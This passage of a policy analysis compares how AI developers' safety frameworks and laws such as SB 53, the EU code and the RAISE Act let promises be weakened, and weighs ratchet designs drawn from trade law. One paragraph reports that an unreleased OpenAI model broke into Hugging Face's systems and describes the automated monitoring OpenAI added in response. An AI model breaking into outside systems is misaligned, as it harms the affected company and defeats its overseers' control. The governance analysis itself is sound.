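| A rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay work |

The two promises to delay leave a large gap. Suppose two rivals have highly capable models, one with excellent safeguards and one with poor ones. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not in the lead and not every rival is careful. Anthropic may still have to try to match the careful rival's better safeguards, but it can keep training and releasing models in the meantime.

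Anthropic gives a situation much like this as its reason for the rewrite, so the gap is deliberate. Still, it allows a single careless company to release Anthropic from its strongest conditional promise. A tariff binding is stronger in this respect, since a country that promises to charge at most 10 percent on bicycles cannot charge 20 percent just because another country does.

### Revisions since February 2026

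Anthropic revised the policy again within six weeks. Version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified what it means to compress two years of AI progress into one. Some readers had thought a model would meet this test if it made researchers twice as productive, but Anthropic explained that the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities must double. A shortage of computing power, for example, could prevent this even if researchers became twice as productive, so the threshold may be harder to reach than those readers had assumed. Anthropic said the change did not significantly affect the policy's substance. Version 3.1 also states that the company can pause whenever it sees fit, as it already could under earlier versions.

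On the same day, Anthropic updated its Roadmap because it had met two goals. The first was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the work itself. The second was to finish an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

Anthropic applies a version of non-regression to these goals, saying it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. This commitment is about as soft as CAFTA-DR's promise to "strive to ensure" that labour protection does not fall, and whether Anthropic has kept it also depends on its motive. If Anthropic postponed a goal and said that its understanding of the risk had changed, outsiders would find it hard to show that the real reason was its failure to achieve the goal.

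Version 3.2, of 29 April, clearly strengthened the framework. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses, whereas version 3.0 only required Anthropic to consult the Trust about them. This partly answers the objection that Anthropic assesses its own work, although the Trust is still part of the company's governance and does not have to request a review.

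The next revision, version 3.3 of 26 May, is harder to classify as stricter or looser. In it, Anthropic changed the threshold for models that could help create new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic said the new wording would better track the threat it was concerned about, but that does not show whether a model would now cross the threshold sooner or later. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3, so specialists can check each change. It listed none for version 3.0, which it had rewritten throughout. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

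### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, is closer to Anthropic's old approach. It sets safeguards that the company must meet on its own and then allows an exception. A model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. If another developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it:

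- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was one of the main targets of criticism when OpenAI published it. Its conditions make it stricter than an unconditional right to weaken safeguards when a rival does. One condition is that OpenAI acknowledge the change publicly, which would give staff, customers and governments a chance to object.

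The conditions about risk offer less protection. The more danger a rival has already created, the more easily OpenAI can argue that lowering its own safeguards adds little risk. The final limit depends on how protective the rival's safeguards are. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 9 out of 10 and a careless rival's scored 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4 and still be more protective.

OpenAI's clause resembles rebalancing between the EU and the United Kingdom because both depend on the other side's current standards. But a rebalancing tariff puts pressure on the side with lower standards. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response to a careless developer, that developer loses nothing, while the public faces two poorly protected systems instead of one. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the clause's conditions.

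### Which OpenAI framework is in force

OpenAI has had two frameworks since May 2026. The newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, and it contains no clause about careless rivals. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under the older framework, it would therefore still have to satisfy the newer one, which prohibits releasing a model whose remaining risk is above the level OpenAI considers acceptable. OpenAI must publish material changes to the newer framework, with reasons, within 30 days of making them.

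The newer document also covers some risks that OpenAI had moved out of the Preparedness Framework's main categories in 2025. One is harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical capability and expected to update its Preparedness Framework before it reached that level. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it still linked to the April 2025 framework.

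OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated at the end of September that the company was still working on a framework to set out its new practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the company's current safeguards, including a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework by early December, so the clause on careless rivals probably still applies.

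### Stricter safeguards ahead of the written rules

OpenAI's practice became stricter in 2026, while the text of its safety framework stayed the same. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In August it was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

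OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Automated systems now monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, use tools. For Astra, they monitor every use that involves tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

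These measures are costly, which is some evidence that OpenAI is serious about them. But OpenAI is doing more than it has promised in the Preparedness Framework, and this gap is similar to tariff overhang, where a country applies a lower tariff than the maximum it has committed to. Until OpenAI writes the new monitoring into the framework, it can relax the monitoring without amending the framework.

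## What the law requires when an AI safety framework changes

If OpenAI wrote its new monitoring into a framework that California law covers, it could remove the monitoring later as long as it published and explained the change. European rules limit how weak a framework can become, and bills before the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models. But as far as is known, none of these measures forbids a developer from promising less than it did before.

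### California's Senate Bill 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) puts its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights.

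The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out.

Suppose a developer's framework promises tests every three months, and the developer now wants to test once a year. The developer itself decides whether the change is material. If it is, the developer can apparently switch to the new schedule at once and publish it up to 30 days later. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was stricter because it required publication before a change took effect.

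The law does not require the justification to be a good one. The developer could write that frequent tests cost too much, as long as that is its real reason, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

The law allows the new text to be weaker. It must still cover all ten subjects, but the developer can describe a less demanding approach to any of them. The legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency", and the amendment rule does little more than that.

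The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Lawmakers reduced this maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

A developer that skips its March tests could owe this penalty. If it changes the schedule in February and publishes the change with a reason, it owes nothing. A company that expects to miss a commitment therefore has good reason to amend it first. Readers at least get an accurate text, which is better than a strict framework that nobody follows. Article XXVIII also lets governments change a promise lawfully, but they normally have to compensate the trading partners affected.

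Employees who think a change is dangerous have some protection. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for these risks if they tell the attorney general, with reasonable cause, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. This protection applies even if the developer has followed every rule for amending its framework.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code, in which the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers severe risks. The chapter's drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties.

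The first signatories in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

A signatory must keep its framework "at least state-of-the-art". It must reassess the framework every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reason to think it is no longer adequate, for example after a serious incident. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. Within five business days of confirming an update, the company must send the unredacted text to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. California allows 30 days and lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

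Even under a weaker framework, the code allows a signatory to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. This requirement is close to the promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026, and it has no exception for cases where rivals are careless. A signatory that drops such a promise from its own policy therefore still has a similar commitment under the code.

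But each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must define and justify measurable risk tiers, including at least one higher than its model has reached, and allow a safety margin. The code does not specify how dangerous a model may be in each tier. If a new model reached a higher tier, its developer could rewrite the criteria to accept the higher risk, and the AI Office would have to judge whether the justification was good enough.

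The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* adds that enforcement for existing models starts only in 2027. Article 101 of the act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

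These powers apply to breaches of the act, not the code. A company that departs from the code can argue that it meets its legal duties in another way, so weakening a framework below the state of the art would not automatically lead to a fine.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to change it. The amendments she signed in March 2026 align the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

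The final law uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to publish frameworks and follow them. Because the law follows California's so closely, it probably also lets developers weaken their frameworks if they publish and explain the change.

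New York, however, will have a new office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could perhaps specify which changes a developer must explain, a question that California's law leaves open. It is less clear whether the office could forbid a developer from weakening its framework. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

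### Promises outside the compliance document

Anthropic has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. OpenAI similarly has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework. The rules on amendment may not cover a promise that appears only in a voluntary document.

Suppose a developer's voluntary policy promises to pause if it cannot make a model safe, and its compliance framework does not mention pausing. If the developer deletes the promise, it can say that the framework covered by California law has not changed, so it doesn't have to publish or justify anything.

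The attorney general could dispute this. The law defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a voluntary safety policy fits that description. The developer could reply that the law requires it to publish "a" framework on the ten subjects, which it has done. This reply is fairly strong, because if every document that fitted the definition counted, a company might have to publish its internal safety manuals too.

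California's ban on misleading statements is broader, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company promised on its website to pause but had privately decided never to do so, it would take a legal risk by leaving the promise up. It could openly delete the promise without misleading anyone, so the law does more to keep a voluntary policy accurate than to prevent the company from changing it.

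The gap is probably smaller in the EU. A signatory's framework must describe, at a high level, the safeguards the company uses, those it plans to use, and those it would need at each risk tier. A promise of stronger security for more dangerous models should therefore appear in the framework, and a company that removed the promise would have to record the change in the changelog. The company could still leave out promises that go beyond what the code requires.

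Even if California's amendment rule had clearly covered Anthropic's voluntary policy, it would have changed little in February 2026. Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect and explained its reasons, which met the rule's 30-day deadline. Covering voluntary policies could also lead developers to promise less, because they could be fined for breaking any of their promises. Countries similarly set their bound tariffs high to keep room for later increases.

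### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026. The July version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has an amendment rule much like California's. A large developer would have 30 days to publish a justification for a material modification to its framework. The bill defines a material modification as a "significant change" to the framework, including a change to how the developer assesses or reduces catastrophic risk, and directs a new Commerce Department official to write more precise criteria.

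The same official would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The requirements would have to cover a list of subjects similar to California's, so they might call for only a description of each. Regulators could also use them to limit how weak a safeguard may be.

The July text would also require every large developer to have an annual outside audit of whether it had followed its framework. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the framework was adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months.

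Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of this standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. The verifier would therefore have good reason to object to a dangerous change. But it would compare the new framework with the standard rather than with the previous version, so a developer with very strong safeguards could weaken them considerably before the verifier had to object.

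The penalties would also be heavier than California's. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that ignored its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million.

Trahan has since revised the bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. They mention no rule on amending frameworks in the other two proposals, which would mainly regulate the models themselves.

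Senator Adam Schiff announced one of these, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer could presumably still weaken its framework, but it would risk being refused approval for its next model.

The other is a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which follows an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before release or internal use, and models would have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also require a developer to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and keep to them.

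The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer that weakened its safeguards could then face larger claims if its model caused harm. But the people at risk could claim compensation only after a model had harmed them, whereas an exporter under Article XXVIII can claim it when a commitment is weakened. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in early 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028.

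### Whether any of these rules is a ratchet

The table shows which of the five amendment rules each instrument follows.

| Instrument | Amendment rule | Limit on a weaker framework |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Notice and reasons, up to 30 days after the change | It must still cover the ten subjects |
| EU code of practice | Notice and reasons, with the text going to the AI Office within five business days | It must be at least state-of-the-art, and the developer must find the risks acceptable |
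| New York's RAISE Act | Probably notice and reasons | Probably similar to California's, unless the regulator adds more |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Notice and reasons, within 30 days | Federal minimum requirements, with outside assessment of the largest developers |
| MONITOR Act | No known rule for frameworks | The government could refuse to approve a model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | No known rule for frameworks | Models must meet government standards |
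| Voluntary policies outside these rules | Free amendment, apart from the company's own procedures | None |

No instrument in the table is known to contain a true ratchet or to require compensation when a developer weakens a promise. Several set, or would set, a minimum standard, but a developer that has promised more can still lower its promises to that minimum.

The EU's state-of-the-art duty comes closest to a ratchet, because the minimum rises as safety methods improve. A signatory would find it hard to justify dropping a safeguard that developers had shown to work well. But the baseline is the best current practice in the field, regardless of what the developer promised earlier. Under the code, a signatory also no longer has to protect a model's weights from theft once another company has released a more capable model for anyone to download.

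## Whether AI safety frameworks could have a ratchet

If a country raises its duty on bicycles, Vietnam can respond by withdrawing a trade concession that the country's exporters value, which gives the country a reason not to raise the duty. AI developers can't deter each other this way, because if one weakens its safeguards and a rival responds by weakening its own, both save money and the public bears the added risk.

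If one AI developer drops a safeguard and a rival retaliates by dropping its own, the retaliation harms the public further and costs the first developer little or nothing. Suppose two developers each spend 10 on a safeguard that spares the public an expected loss of 30. If the first drops its safeguard, it saves 10 and the public is worse off by 30. If the second follows, it also saves 10, and the harm to the public doubles to 60. The first developer may lose the advantage it hoped to gain over its rival, but it keeps its saving.

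A developer that keeps a burdensome safeguard may help its rivals. Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies close behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning".

Competition can also encourage developers to keep safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, the company he runs, asks new employees to tell the firms they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, those firms become much more interested in the practices. If he is right, a developer that drops a safeguard may lose recruits. But applicants can choose a company with the safeguard only while one still has it, so this pressure weakens as more companies drop it.

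### Who could hold the claim

Rivals would have more reason to object if they had to pay for each other's disasters. A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them caused but could not pay for. It is modeled on the American state associations through which insurers cover a failed competitor's claims. If a model caused $300 billion in damage and its developer could pay only $100 billion, the other companies would share the remaining $200 billion. A competitor's carelessness would then cost them money, as a higher tariff costs an exporter money. However, they would owe nothing until a disaster happened, and the worst disasters might cost more than the whole industry could pay.

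Business customers could write a remedy into their contracts, such as a refund if the developer weakens its framework. But customers bear only a small part of the risk from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and some would rather have faster progress. In September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down, which they said would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

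A regulator is a more natural holder of the claim because it can act for people who have no contract with the developer, but it may come under political pressure to accept a poor offer. An independent body would have more distance from politics but would need power over the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model's deployment, whereas Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one. An evaluator without that power could announce that a developer had offered too little for a withdrawn promise, but the developer could go ahead anyway.

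The developer could offer another safeguard, a delay, better access for outside evaluators, or money as compensation. A safeguard or a delay can reduce the public's risk directly, while money reduces it only if someone spends it well. No sum would make up for the worst outcomes.

### What AI proposals have borrowed from trade and climate law

Several writers have looked to trade or climate agreements for ways to govern AI, mostly with governments in mind. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on the WTO's system of dispute settlement and arbitration, with clear rules that take account of everyone's interests. Such a system would help decide whether a party had broken a commitment, but it would not by itself set the terms for changing one.

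Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, comes closer to a ratchet in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations. She proposes common definitions of frontier models, mandatory incident reports, shared evaluation standards and independent testing. Technical and political bodies would regularly review and strengthen all of these. She would add verification of the kind used in nuclear agreements, because trust between the United States and China is weak. Verification would address one of the Paris Agreement's main weaknesses, that each government judges its own progress.

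In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) treats the Paris Agreement as a warning. Governments took 21 years of annual conferences to reach it, and its central provisions on cutting emissions are not binding. He argues that AI is moving too fast for such a slow process and that governments should start work on binding agreements, even if they only prepare texts to use when the risks become clearer.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the most detailed treatment of how to relax an AI agreement. It assumes a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model. Finke examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment, including the Paris Agreement, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had served its purpose. The treaties mainly provide for individual states that want to leave early. Finke recommends imposing limits for a fixed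 period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely go further. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

None of these four proposals would make a company compensate anyone for weakening its own safety framework.

### Four designs for one case

Suppose a developer has promised that its next generation of models will have security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing them. Building that security would delay the models by a year, so the developer wants to withdraw the promise and offers in exchange to publish risk reports every three months instead of every six. Anthropic made a larger exchange of this kind in February 2026.

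A ratchet or compensation rule for such a case could take at least four forms. Only one, a statutory floor, has clear advocates. The other three are hypothetical and adapt ideas from trade law, treaties and insurance to a single company's promises.

| Design | Baseline | Judge | Who holds the claim | What happens if the developer offers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | The published framework | The developer, after hearing objections | Nobody | It may go ahead when the period ends |
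| Equivalence test | The old promise | An independent reviewer | The public, through the reviewer | The old promise stays in force |
| Statutory floor | The legal minimum | A regulator, subject to the courts | The public, through the regulator | It may weaken its framework only as far as the minimum |
| Bond | The promise that the bond covers | An independent trustee | A public fund | It loses the money |

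### A waiting period

Under this design, the developer announces the change, gives its reasons and keeps the old promise for a set period. If the period were four months and the developer gave notice on 1 January, it would have to keep the old promise until 1 May. Californian law, by contrast, lets a developer publish a change up to 30 days after making it.

Finke recommends four months' notice for a state leaving his treaty. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond before the data centre opened. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

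A waiting period for companies would instead have to be based on how long regulators, customers and staff need to understand a change and respond. A four-month wait would probably not be a great burden for a major revision, since Anthropic's took about a year to prepare.

Some evidence suggests that having to explain a change discourages a company from weakening its safeguards. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards against misuse, Karnofsky often heard colleagues point out that they would have to justify a proposed change in the next update. He thinks this generally led them to avoid changes that would increase risk, though it didn't rule out any particular change. This is one insider's account of one company, but it suggests that having to announce and explain changes can have an effect even when nobody can veto them.

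In the example, the developer could still drop the security promise on 1 May, whatever critics thought of its reports. It might also have to reveal to potential thieves when its security would fall short. Governments keep their product lists secret in Article XXVIII talks because of a similar problem. A developer could give technical details to a regulator in confidence and publish only the general change. Urgent improvements should not have to wait, since a delay would leave a known weakness in place.

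### A test of equivalence

An equivalence test would let the developer replace the security promise only if an independent reviewer found the new measures at least as protective. This test is stricter than Article XXVIII, which gives trading partners no veto. AI developers cannot usefully retaliate against each other, so the reviewer's power to refuse a change would have to replace retaliation.

The reviewer would have to compare two very different things, such as security against model theft and extra reports. Suppose that theft of the model would cause 1,000 units of harm, and that the promised security would cut the chance of theft from 10 percent a year to 2 percent. The security would then prevent an expected 80 units of harm a year. In exchange for dropping it, the developer offers two extra reports a year. If each has a 5 percent chance of exposing a flaw that would otherwise cause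 200 units of harm, together they would prevent an expected 20 units. The exchange would leave the public worse off by 60 units a year.

Another reviewer might put the chance of theft without the security at only 4 percent. The security would then be worth 20, and the exchange would be exactly fair. Few thefts of this kind are public, so it would be hard to show which reviewer was right.

Real assessments have been about as uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that one risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a well-funded randomised trial. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that small changes to a test's wording can significantly change a model's results.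 It also cites the British government's AI institute, which said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

The old promise may be unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve developers' frameworks and found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them or whether its planned measures were adequate. If a developer has promised only "strong security", the reviewer must first decide what that required.

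Finke describes a general trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. A rule that any offer of quarterly reports would satisfy is easy to check but hardly measures protection against theft. Requiring that the public be equally safe measures the right thing, but experts will disagree about whether the requirement is met. Finke also warns that companies with money at stake will try to satisfy the wording of a condition regardless of its purpose.

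A partial solution is to require that any replacement address the same danger. The developer could offer to keep the model on fewer computers, or to let fewer employees handle it. A reviewer could compare these measures with the original security by asking how each would affect the same attack. Even good quarterly reports would fail this test, because they don't make a model harder to steal.

The reviewer should also give no credit for anything the developer already has to do. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law that would require regular risk reports from frontier developers. If Congress passed such a law and it required quarterly reports, the offer in the example would be worth nothing as compensation.

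### Requiring more than the loss

A stricter rule would require compensation to exceed the estimated loss, for example by half. If the reviewer valued the security at 20, the developer would have to offer measures worth 30.

The margin is useful because the reviewer's errors are unlikely to cancel out. The developer knows its own systems better and chooses which promises to reopen, so it will tend to pick those whose loss the reviewer underestimates. A requirement of 30 would still protect the public if the true loss were 25, but the public would lose 50 if the true loss were 80, so the margin cannot make up for a very poor estimate.

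The margin would also block some good exchanges. A developer could not replace security worth 20 with a measure worth 25 unless it added something else, even though the replacement would be better for the public. Regulators could therefore keep the margin for exchanges between different kinds of measures and waive it when one security measure replaces another.

Article XXVIII, by contrast, seeks to limit compensation to the value of what is withdrawn. This protects a government that faces claims from several exporters, but a developer facing a single reviewer needs that protection less. The people whom a mistake would harm also take no part in the negotiation, which is a good reason to resolve uncertainty against the developer.

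### Finding a reviewer

Even a well-written test needs someone to apply it. Karnofsky gives several reasons why Anthropic did not promise regular outside review sooner. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could criticise the company publicly, and the company could not easily answer without revealing secrets. Many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to them, which creates conflicts of interest. He also expects government agencies to be reluctant to comment publicly on individual companies.

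The Institute for Security and Technology found in June 2026 that most of the institutions needed for OpenAI's plan, including the assessors, did not yet exist. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reaches a similar conclusion about private reviewers. ARI wants the government to do the reviewing at first and to hand some of it to approved private firms if a healthy market develops.

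This may change quickly. Anthropic has started working with evaluators who have access similar to employees', and the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. But an auditor who can check whether a company follows its framework may not be able to judge whether one safeguard is worth as much as another.

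### A statutory floor

A statutory floor is a legal minimum that a developer may not go below, whatever it offers in return. If the minimum for the next generation of models included security against hostile states, the developer in the example would have to build that security or not build the models. If the law required less, the developer could weaken its promise to the legal minimum and would not owe any reports.

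This design has several advocates. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) proposes binding rules, an oversight body with legal powers, fines and licences before deployment. He objects to the clause on careless rivals in Anthropic's earlier policy, and argues that competing companies should not have the power to make that choice. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate in September 2026 for "a strong floor" set by the government, with states free to go further.

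ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* contains the clearest ratchet. A regulator would set safety standards that "never fall below a level already set". The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The government could also use an emergency power, subject to prompt court review, against an imminent threat that the standards did not cover. Because this power is for going beyond the standards, it does not excuse a developer from meeting them.

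ARI's ratchet applies to the government's standards rather than to each company's promises. But ARI would have the regulator draw on industry practice when setting the standards, so a safeguard that several companies adopted voluntarily could later become part of the minimum.

A floor partly solves the problem of careless rivals because it applies to every developer in the country. A developer could no longer argue that domestic competitors had forced it to cut its safeguards, although it could still make that argument about foreign ones.

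The difficult part is deciding on exceptions. A floor with no exceptions would amount to a ban if it required something nobody could do. According to Karnofsky, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, found that the highest of their security levels was not currently possible. A legislature might want to ban models that need such security, but it should do so deliberately.

A sensible exception would allow a developer to replace an outdated measure with one at least as protective. Even with a floor, the regulator would have to judge whether the new measure meets that standard. A wrong judgment would do less damage if the law also named a few protections that a developer may never trade away. An emergency exception would need an end date, as a WTO waiver does, or a temporary reduction could become permanent.

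### A bond

A developer could also post a bond when it makes a promise and forfeit the money if it later withdraws the promise. In the example, suppose a year's delay would cost the developer $5 billion. It would give up a $1 billion bond and drop the security, but it would build the security to avoid losing a $6 billion bond.

The developer and the trustee would settle the price before they knew when the promise would become inconvenient, so the developer could not later argue that the loss was small. Somebody would still have to decide whether a new framework was weaker than the old one, but they would not have to put a value on the difference.

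The size of the bond is a problem. A company would be unlikely to volunteer $6 billion, and it might offer a bond only for promises it was sure to keep. If the law required bonds, a regulator could base the amount on each promise's value to the public, but that estimate would be as uncertain as the equivalence test. The regulator could instead base it on what would deter the developer from breaking the promise, but the developer knows that figure better than anyone else and has a reason to understate it.

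The quarterly reports fit badly into this design. If they reduced the amount the developer forfeited, someone would have to decide how much they were worth, but otherwise the developer would have little reason to offer them.

The forfeited money could go to a public fund for security research or government testing. This would help some of the people at risk, but the model would still be easier to steal. A bond is therefore better suited to a promise that someone else could fulfil instead, such as funding research, than to a promise to maintain the last safeguard against a catastrophe.

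AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a related device, the catastrophe bond, which already exists for natural disasters. Investors receive high returns but lose their money if the disaster happens. An AI catastrophe bond would pay out after a catastrophe, whereas a forfeitable bond would pay out when a developer weakened its promise. Still, investors might demand higher returns from a developer that had just dropped its security, so the change would cost the developer money before anyone was harmed.

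### Outdated measures and timid promises

Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic supports the worry that a ratchet would lock in measures that no longer make sense. To meet its security standard, the company focused on a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. He considers these limits a reasonable bet but worries that they drew effort away from many smaller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. A ratchet on each measure would have made it harder to shift effort back to those improvements.

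The usual answer is to protect the level of safety and leave the method open. This also works better when the danger changes. Suppose a rule requires special safeguards for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and each year better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability. After three years, a developer could match a model at the original threshold with about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations and avoid the rule, so the protection would have weakened even though the threshold hadn't changed. Scholefield and colleagues found that treaty proposals generally provide for regular revision of such thresholds, and that some researchers want it every couple of months.

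A harder objection is that a ratchet would lead developers to promise less at the outset. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat any loosening as dishonourable. Governments appear to have reasoned the same way when they set bound tariffs well above the duties they charge.

This is a strong argument against applying a ratchet to every voluntary promise. It has less force against a statutory floor, which a company cannot lower by promising less, or a waiting period, which only delays a change. For new and uncertain safeguards, a regulator could let developers make promises with an end date. A company could then try a safeguard for a year and drop it afterwards without owing anything, much as Viet Nam could test more open investment rules during its three-year standstill.

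Karnofsky himself thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change every policy for any reason. An equivalence test follows that principle in theory, but a reviewer who cannot tell good replacements from bad ones would slow down both.

### Moving a promise instead of breaking it

A developer could get around any of these designs. For example, it could keep a promise of security against hostile states but raise the threshold at which a model needs it. It could also move the promise to a list of goals or recommendations that the ratchet does not cover, much as Anthropic did with security against theft by states.

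A reviewer could catch many such changes by applying the old and new texts to the same set of models. If a planned model would have needed the stronger security under the old framework but not under the new one, the developer has weakened its promise, whichever words it changed. The rule would also have to cover every public safety commitment, wherever the developer publishes it.

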